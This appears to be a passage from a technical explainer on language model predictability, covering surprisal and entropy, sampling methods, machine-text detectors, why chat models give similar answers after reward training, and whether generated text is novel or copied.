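Human texts and the best-rated machine texts had surprisal clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated had much lower surprisal. Highly rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random draws did, and texts in that range had higher average ratings. This supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that raters were responding to surprisal itself, since they may have marked down the loops that greedy decoding and beam search tend to produce. Being close to the entropy also can't be enough to make a text good, because unaltered samples are close to it by construction and can still be incoherent.

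*Locally Typical Sampling* makes the stronger claim that each word of natural text tends to have a surprisal close to the entropy at that point. Meister and colleagues measured the gap between the two in human text for three tasks, and the values peaked near zero. A centre near zero is weak evidence for the claim, because a well-trained model's average surprisal on human text should match its average entropy anyway, so the narrowness of the peak matters more.

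They turned the idea into a decoding method called locally typical sampling. It adds tokens in order of how close their information content is to the entropy, until their total probability reaches a threshold. In the sentence about the cat, the entropy is 1.75 bits, so the order is "floor" (2 bits), "mat" (1 bit), then "roof" and "wall" (3 bits each). With a threshold of 0.7, the method keeps "floor" and "mat", the same two as nucleus sampling. With a threshold of 0.2, it keeps only "floor" and drops the most probable word. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, found that locally typical sampling with a threshold of 0.2 dropped the most probable token at 8.8% of steps. Nearly all the other methods they examined always keep that token.

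The practical benefit of locally typical sampling is small. People rated stories from its two versions 4.15 and 4.13, stories from nucleus sampling 4.09 and 4.13, and human stories 4.12, with standard errors of 0.02. Later comparisons have not found a clear winner among such methods. In 50 human comparisons of quality in *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025), a newer entropy-based method beat locally typical sampling 16 times, lost 13 times and tied 21 times. Another popular method, min-p, keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined min-p and found no advantage over ordinary sampling or nucleus sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

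Preference training complicates the relationship between probability and quality. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) consider a model trained to get a high reward r, a score meant to reflect people's preferences, without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability q of a text y is related to its old probability p by

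log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − constant,

where β determines how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. By equipartition, the average of log q over a large batch of samples is nearly fixed. If one large batch has a higher average reward than another, its average log-probability under the original model must therefore be lower. They found this trade-off in artificial examples and in public preference-trained models. It holds between the averages of large batches. Among individual texts the trend can be different, an instance of what statisticians call Simpson's paradox, which also appeared in their experiments.

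### Who is trying to predict the text?

Surprisal always depends on somebody's probabilities, so the same text can be fully predictable to one person and very hard to predict for another.

Anyone with the same model, prompt, decoding settings and random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) can reproduce the output token for token. Mudireddy and colleagues therefore define a model's output as a deterministic function of the prompt and a pseudo-random sequence. In practice, the computing conditions must also match. Khanbayov and Kurban processed texts one at a time because a model's scores shift slightly with the number of texts a machine handles at once.

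Someone who has the model and the prompt but not the seed can work out the probability of every next token, but not which token the program will draw. For the end of the cat sentence, this person's average surprisal is the entropy, 1.75 bits. Their best guess is "mat", which is right half the time. For a long answer, the best guess at the exact text will almost certainly be wrong.

A person using a chat app usually knows the prompt but not the model's probabilities or the seed. Any mismatch between the reader's expectations and those probabilities raises the average surprisal, as it does for an imperfect model in training. If all four endings of the cat sentence seem equally likely to the reader, the average is 2 bits instead of 1.75. The complaint that machine text is predictable comes mostly from readers in this position, and they are unlikely to mean that they could have predicted the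 next paragraph word for word.

### Exact words, answers and style

Such readers can often predict the content of a reply. The chain rule splits the entropy of a reply into the entropy of its answer and the entropy of its wording given that answer. Suppose a reply has an entropy of 100 bits, and the model gives one of two possible answers 95% of the time. The choice of answer accounts for only 0.3 bits, and the wording accounts for the other 99.7.

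Khanbayov and Kurban found that changing the sampling method can change a model's wording with little effect on its accuracy. They ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on school mathematics problems with min-p and with nucleus sampling. Both versions used the same random draws, so their texts stayed identical until the settings led them to choose different tokens. After 256 tokens, 73% of the pairs had diverged, and after 1,024 tokens, 93.5% had. In one example, the texts split at the ninth token, explained the problem differently and reached the same correct answer. The researchers measured accuracy for eight pairs of settings, and it never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points within a pair.

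Style can be recognisable even when wording and content both vary. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They gave current chat models one text at a time and asked which developer's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right one for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, no chat model did better than 35%, perhaps because some of their models had learned from the output of larger competitors. Recognising a style in a finished text is much easier than predicting the text, just as one can recognise a friend's letter without knowing beforehand what it would say. (Whether repeated requests also produce the same ideas is a separate matter.)

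### What detectors can tell

If machine text is more predictable than human text, a program should be able to identify it by its low surprisal. This works fairly well on older models. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used small public models to measure the perplexity of answers by people, ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. Machine answers had lower perplexity, and perplexity alone gave an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5. At least for Mistral, part of the gap came from decoding rather than the model itself, because they generated its answers with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

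The result also depends on how predictability is measured. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text in 200 samples, with wide overlap. Yet the machine text was harder to compress with gzip, which saves space by exploiting repeated strings, possibly because the models chose likely words from a wider vocabulary. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, machine texts, unlike human texts, became more compressible as they got longer.

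Newer models are harder to detect this way, especially without access to the model that wrote the text. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, tested detectors on text that recent public models had written in response to instructions. The detectors never saw the instructions. The table gives average AUROC when the detector used an unrelated small model and when it used the model that wrote the text. (The second column leaves out one of the five models.)

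| Detector | Unrelated model | Model that wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Average entropy | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Binoculars | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Entropy fluctuations | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Binoculars divides the text's surprisal under one model by the surprisal expected from a second model's predictions, to allow for topics that are inherently hard to predict. Its score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 when it can use the model that generated the text, an advantage outsiders don't have. The new method in the last row measures how sharply entropy rises and falls along the text. Wang and colleagues expected entropy to change more gradually in human writing, because people spread information evenly, and machine text to alternate between predictable stretches and points where several continuations are plausible. The measure worked well on most material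 but scored only 0.56 on short answers to biomedical questions.

Detectors that learn from examples do much better. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a much larger test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each identified 97% of entirely machine-made texts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 human texts, and Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one.

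But this success can disappear with a new model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Four public detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, missed more than two thirds of every model's rewrites. Detectors they trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models usually worked too, but caught just 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. This suggests that detectors do not mainly pick up a general tendency to write probable text, because a change in vocabulary would then matter less.

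Rewritten text is a hard case for detectors because its content is still human. Even so, the results suggest that good detectors rely on habits of style that differ between models. People have such habits too. Claude Fable 5.2, using only the text, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020 that had never been public. A recognizable style therefore doesn't show that a writer, whether human or machine, always chooses the most probable sentence.

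### Unpredictable is not the same as original

High surprisal doesn't prove that a text is original. A program that picks each character at random from 26 letters and a space has an entropy of 4.75 bits per character, nearly five times Shannon's estimate for English. A page of 2,000 such characters has a surprisal of 9,500 bits. The page is worthless, even though almost certainly nobody has written it before.

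Raising the temperature of a language model moves its output in this direction by making the next word harder to guess, but it doesn't favor better words. In the cat sentence, a misspelling and an inspired ending could have the same probability, and so the same surprisal. Even if surprise is one ingredient of creative work, telling the two apart requires judging what the words mean and whether they are good.

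## Why do chat models give such similar answers?

Someone who asks a chat model for a metaphor about time will probably get a river. The wording varies between answers, but the idea is often the same, even across models from different companies. Post-training explains much of this because it changes what the model's probabilities represent. A base model's probabilities approximate how people continue a text. A chat model's probabilities also reflect the example answers and scores used to train it, so its most probable answer may not be one that people often write.

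### Similar answers to open-ended requests

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, asking for things such as stories, slogans and ideas. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, and each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

They compared the answers with an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match. It is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

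In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though both belong to the Qwen family and may share training data.

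In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' metaphors about time in two dimensions. They saw two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Other images formed a long tail that included a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). These shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the data they obtained from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%.

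The answers therefore had one dominant idea rather than two. This corrects the original description but hardly makes the models look more varied, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers are concentrated. They point out that time was a favourable topic for showing this concentration, since it was among the least varied of the 12 they tried.

Their objection to the similarity threshold matters more. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, depending on the method used to sort answers by idea. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all pairs of answers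 from the same model passed 0.8, in a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient image for time, and people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but dropped them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

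### One-word answers

Similarity scores are unnecessary when every answer is a single word, because two answers either match or differ. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and ran each prompt eight times per model.

Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. The median share of the top answer was 58%, but answers varied much more in some categories. Honesty, the most common virtue, made up only 23%. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

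Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup were mustard.

Parikh scored each model by the average surprisal of its answers under the distribution of the other models' answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, at 1.00 bit, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least, at 5.30 bits. A low score means that a model gives the same answers as the other models. A model can give the same answer every time and still differ from the others. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most models chose cheddar.

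Unlike the studies of metaphors, the census compares models with people. For 20 of the categories, Parikh used a survey from around 2004 in which American students listed as many examples as they could, and counted only each person's first example. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named oak first. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it was only 3 of 828 model answers.

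The models' answers were clearly more varied than the students' in one category, which asked for a country. There, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others.

Listing examples is a different task from giving one answer, and American students are a narrow group. But a more mixed group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. Counting each model eight times doesn't fully explain the gap either. When Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, the top answer still got 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the people's, across the 14 categories with full human data.

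### Longer answers in 13 languages

Longer texts show a similar gap. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a collection in which volunteers had written about three answers to each prompt. They had 23 models with public weights answer each prompt 50 times, for a total of 448,500 answers.

| The two answers come from | Average similarity |
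|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between two models and two people, because no one can ask the same person a question 50 times and get independent answers. The two models' answers were more alike than the two people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, which the models handled poorly. In the other results too, models that translated well into a language tended to give more uniform answers in it. Some of the variety in languages the models handled poorly came from the smallest models, which sometimes produced nonsense.

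The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting every text to 500 characters, which barely changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers. They did not repeat this check for pairs of different models. The study also had only three human answers per prompt. Still, it provides some of the human evidence that the original work on metaphors lacked, and its results are consistent with that work.

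### Common words are not the explanation

Word frequency in the training text mostly fails to explain why models give such similar answers, according to Parikh's test using word counts from several large collections. The winning answer had the highest word count of the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 different words the models picked. If models had drawn answers in proportion to word frequency, the winning answers would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%.

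This rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, because a word's overall frequency is not the same as its probability after a given prompt. Oak may well be the tree people most often give as an example, but a base model that had learned this perfectly would name oak about as often as people do, so an increase from 31% to 95% needs a further cause.

### What reward training aims at

Many chat models go through a training stage that rewards some answers more than others. The reward can come from a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Training for reward alone might lead a model to produce strange text, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with.

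Let p(y) be the starting model's probability for an answer y, q(y) the new model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible q follows in three steps. Writing r(y) as β ln e^(r(y)/β) allows the two sums to be combined:

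J(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / (p(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The terms p(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not generally sum to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution:

q*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is smallest only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique best distribution. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. (The equation from Tan and colleagues in the discussion of probability and quality is the logarithm of this formula.)

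GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this result to ask whether training would produce varied answers even if it worked perfectly. They compared the probabilities of two answers, a and b. Z cancels out, which leaves

q*(a)/q*(b) = [p(a)/p(b)] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and their rewards are 0.8 and 0.9, a β of 0.01 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1. A difference in reward that most readers would hardly notice can therefore eliminate an answer in practice.

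The table applies the formula to the sentence about the cat. In the third and fourth columns, "roof" has a reward 0.1 higher than the other endings. In the last column, "mat" and "wall" count as correct, with a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0.

| Ending | Starting model | "roof" slightly better, β = 0.1 | "roof" slightly better, β = 0.01 | "mat" and "wall" correct, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
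| mat | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.0002 | 0.80 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| roof | 0.125 | 0.28 | 0.9997 | below 0.0001 |
| wall | 0.125 | 0.10 | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |

With the weak penalty (β = 0.01), the model writes "roof" almost every time, although only one person in eight would. The word's high probability now reflects a slightly higher score rather than its frequency in human text.

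The formula also gives the value of β below which a rare but better answer becomes more likely than a common one. For "roof" and "mat", that value is 0.1/ln 4, or about 0.07. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a small artificial problem. They calculated that the preference should switch at a β of 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds stay as they were. In the last column, "mat" is still four times as probable as "wall", and changing β would not alter that. Both become more probable as the wrong endings disappear, but the rarer correct answer does not catch up. This case is common in mathematics and programming, where a checking program often gives every correct answer the same reward. (Whether such training also gives a model new abilities is a separate question.)

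*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes, more optimistically, that the penalty prevents collapse, because any answer with a probability above zero in the starting model also has a probability above zero in the optimum. The mathematics is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice, so this guarantee does little to ensure that users see varied answers.

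### Why actual training can narrow further

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with ordinary training, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which had been more probable at the start. Unless the starting odds were already extreme, the formula does not explain why the model stopped giving an equally rewarded answer, so the training process itself probably contributed.

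*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes how this could happen. During reward training, a model learns from its own samples, so an answer that comes up more often is also reinforced more often. In the example with two correct endings, "mat" initially comes up four times as often as "wall" and is reinforced four times as much, which increases its lead. Without a penalty, every split of probability between "mat" and "wall" earns the same average reward, so nothing restores the balance.

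Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when training maximises average reward alone. In this example, though, the drift would slow as the wrong endings disappeared, because the size of each update depends on how much better an answer scores than the average. How far a real model drifts therefore depends partly on when its developers stop training.

### Where the variety is lost

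Much of the variety in a model's answers can disappear before reward training begins, so reward training cannot be the whole explanation. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next token in example answers. This is often followed by training on preferences between pairs of answers, and then by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

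In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how each stage of post-training affected output diversity in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published intermediate versions. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries and stories, and drew 16 answers per prompt. They measured diversity mainly by the average difference in meaning between the answers, calculated from embeddings.

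The versions belong to three lines. Think models reason at length before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models go from the base model to reinforcement learning without the example and preference stages. The table shows how much diversity changes at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Example answers | Preferences | Checkable rewards | Diversity kept |
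|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the Think line's loss of diversity came from training on example answers, a stage that uses no rewards. Two other language models wrote those examples. Since next-token training makes a model's probabilities match its data, a likely explanation is that Think learned the narrow habits of those models. Instruct's training started from the already narrowed Think model but used examples from more varied sources, and at this stage it regained about 40% of the lost diversity in a typical task.

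The small loss in RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not have to remove much variety. But Olmo's developers used no KL penalty at that stage, so the formula for the optimum does not apply directly. The formula fits the preference stage more closely, because direct preference optimization, the method used there, includes such a penalty.

The narrowing came with a large gain in quality. A language model acting as judge preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Sixteen stories from the base model counted as 6.9 clearly different texts on a measure of variety, and 16 from either Think or Instruct counted as about 2.6. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. Think and Instruct are therefore better for someone who wants one good story, but they may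 disappoint someone who wants ten different ones.

In Think's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct words would have made it seem that the stories had become more diverse.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Their removal explained more than 90% of the loss on one set of programming problems, roughly 40% on school and competition mathematics, and about 17% on instructions with strict format requirements. The rest of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike.

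Similar answers can also make repeated attempts less useful. A common way to improve accuracy is to generate many answers and keep the most frequent one. On school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that this method added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's, which was already at 93%. On questions about popular misconceptions, the method lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

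Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the similarity. Turning off Think's reasoning made it much less accurate in mathematics and programming but did not restore the variety of its answers. For single words, however, Parikh's census found that 22 of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off gave more conventional answers with it on. The two measures differ, since Parikh compared a model's choices with those of other models, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared a model's answers with one another.

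### Are base models already predisposed?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that supervised fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences that base models already have. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, the five topics they planned to test. The fine-tuned model still favoured a particular image for each topic except hope, where its answers were more varied.

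The next experiment added one metaphor for each of the five topics to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for a topic, that image's share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share stayed between 1% and 12%. A single metaphor about food had no effect. After training on one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It started to use the sandwich comparison only when the example appeared five to seven times.

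The researchers then tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. When the prompt introduced a metaphor about time, Llama's images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." added before the same prompt, Llama used a river in 87% of its metaphors. With this opening, the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases.

This suggests that the diversity of a base model's output depends on the kind of text it is continuing. Conventional metaphors are apparently likely when that text is a reply from a cheerful assistant. This may be partly because the web text used for training now includes answers from older chatbots. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which converged with the least encouragement. If so, the preference exists before a model's own post-training but comes partly from the post-training of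 earlier models.

Karouzos and Fortier agree that much of the narrowing has happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Karouzos and colleagues think the choice of fine-tuning examples largely determines when and how sharply variety falls, and they advise developers to take examples from more sources. But Fortier and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because their examples could strengthen a preference the model already had much more easily than create a new one.

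The experiments differ too much to settle the matter. Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models trained on millions of examples, and those models differed in more than their data. Fortier and colleagues controlled the examples carefully, but changed only a few dozen and studied only metaphors. Karouzos and colleagues' results partly support Fortier and colleagues' view, since Think and Instruct ended up almost equally diverse after training on different examples.

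Parikh's tests on public training stages support parts of both accounts. For each category, Parikh took about six leading answers from the census and checked how base models ranked them. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that percentage, but in the largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, it raised the favourite's share of the probability among those answers from 0.44 to 0.58. This fits the idea that the ranking comes from the base model and fine-tuning shifts more probability to the top answer.

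But some preferences seem to arise after pretraining. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word. It chose the word 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and only 2% of the time after later training stages.

Developers can also make a model less conventional. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and the newer v3.2 descend from the same base model, but Parikh measured an average surprisal of 1.61 bits for v3-0324 and 3.23 for v3.2. The number of categories in which the model gave the same answer all eight times fell from 35 to 7. Most of the difference came from v3.2 spreading its probability more widely, since the gap shrank considerably under greedy decoding.

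### What users can do

Changing the sampling method helps less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, and 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7. They took this as a sign that developers need to change how models are trained. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, especially since min-p had shown no clear advantage in variety before then.

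They tried changing the prompt instead. Their five new versions included requests to avoid clichés, to write as a poet known for startling images, and to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Across 12 topics and 15 models, all five usually made the answers more varied in meaning. The most effective versions reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified.

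The evidence for a greater variety of ideas is weaker. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. The share of answers with no clearly identifiable idea rose from 20% to around 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the new answers were any good.

Asking models for something unusual can also replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. The models avoided apples, but most chose the same well-known exotic fruits.

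Asking for several answers at once may be more useful. In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 answers about time listed several metaphors even though the prompt asked for only one. Of the 37 images for time in the data, 26 appeared only in these lists. The models could produce these alternatives but rarely used one when they gave a single metaphor.

Asking a different model also adds some variety. Davey and colleagues found that answers from two models were less alike than repeated answers from one model.

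The requested format also affects how similar the answers are. Software often asks for answers in JSON, a standard way of labelling data. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Parikh added a request for JSON to 31 of the one-word prompts. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. But asking for the answer in square brackets made the models' answers slightly more varied overall.

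### What developers can do

Developers can change the reward so that the best distribution is varied. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which first sets a threshold for good answers and finds the good answer with the highest starting probability. Every other good answer then gets the same reward as that one, plus a bonus that cancels its lower starting probability. At a β of 0.1, "wall" would need a bonus of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, to become as probable as "mat".

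In many runs of the task with the numbers 1 and 2, the model trained with MARA learned to give both about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on open-ended requests and scored its answers with a reward model that they had not used in training. The two versions of MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for a standard method, and averaged 4.14 and 4.62 clearly distinct answers, compared with 3.96. But a measure of difference in meaning did not improve and remained below its level before training.

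Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the answer occurs in the current batch, which removes the advantage that common answers have. In the ideal case, each answer's probability becomes proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good targets, a standard method converged on one, while the modified version found all four.

Other proposals change the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have relied too much on the standard KL penalty and neglected other ways of measuring the distance from the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a different penalty is not enough by itself. Some researchers had expected that swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would protect variety. The swap changes the optimum, but equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to one another.

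## Is generated text new or copied?

Two chat models can give nearly the same answer even if neither copied it, so the similarity doesn't prove that they are repeating existing text. People who call a model's output the most probable text often assume that it is copied.

In *Why AI can’t take over creative writing* (2025), the computer scientist David Poole describes text generation as "plagiarism, one word at a time". He argues that a word gets a high probability because it appears in similar contexts in many of the training texts, so drawing a word from the model's distribution is like choosing a passage with a similar context and copying its next word.

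This is a reasonable account of where a base model's probabilities come from. In 1948, Shannon generated text by taking each next word from a book, which was almost literally this kind of copying. But a text can be new even if its author copied every word this way.

### Familiar steps and new sentences

Suppose a corpus contains only two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the floor". A program looks at the last two words it has written, finds a place in the corpus where they occur together, and copies the next word. If it starts with "the cat", it must continue with "sat on the". After "on the", it can copy either "mat" or "floor". Half the time it will write "the cat sat on the floor", which is not in the corpus.

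A language model can take thousands of words into account instead of two. After a few sentences, the exact context has usually never appeared in the corpus, so there is no next word to copy. The model has to rely on similar contexts, and Poole's argument leaves open what makes two contexts similar. Much of what a network learns in training is which contexts to treat as similar.

A rough count shows how quickly possible texts outnumber existing ones as length increases. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the first Llama model's vocabulary as 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3.3 × 10¹³ sequences of three tokens and 10¹⁸ of four. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched training corpora including one of 4.2 trillion tokens. Only one sequence of a given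 length can start at each token, so that corpus contains at most about one in eight of the possible three-token sequences and four in a million of the four-token ones.

This count proves little by itself, because nearly all of the missing sequences are gibberish. Counting only the continuations a model would plausibly write is more useful. At an entropy of 1 bit per token, a single prompt has about 2⁴², or 4.4 trillion, typical continuations of 42 tokens, more than the number of tokens in the corpus. At 2 bits per token, it has that many typical continuations of just 21 tokens.

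Even the better count shows only that plenty of new text is possible. A model could still give most of its probability to memorised passages, as Llama 3.1 8B did with *Alice in Wonderland*. To find out whether models' output is new, researchers have to compare it with existing text.

### Measuring new wording

Most comparisons use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest measure of novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in a given corpus. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) uses this share to judge how rare the answers in creativity tests are. The table shows this measure for "the cat sat on the floor", with the two original sentences as the corpus.

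| Length n | n-grams in the sentence | Absent from the corpus | Share absent | Words outside any match of n or more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Every three-word sequence in the same sentence is familiar, but every six-word sequence is new. The same pattern appears in large corpora at slightly greater lengths. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used n-grams of length four to six because nearly all shorter ones already occur in the training data and nearly all longer ones do not. A percentage of new n-grams therefore means little unless researchers measure human writing in the same way.

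An n-gram measure also shows only whether wording is new to a corpus, which is just one kind of novelty. The sentence "the cat sat on the floor" could be new to a corpus without being surprising or containing a new idea.

### Comparisons with human writing

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) developed a set of tests called RAVEN and applied it to GPT-2 and three other early models. They compared each model's output with human-written text from that model's test data.

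The sampled text was substantially less novel than the human text at small scales, such as the grammatical link between two words, but at least as novel at the scale of whole sentence structures. The models therefore tended to build new sentences from familiar parts. They also sometimes copied long passages from the training data, in some cases more than 1,000 words. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical, but it fairly often contained contradictions or other errors of meaning.

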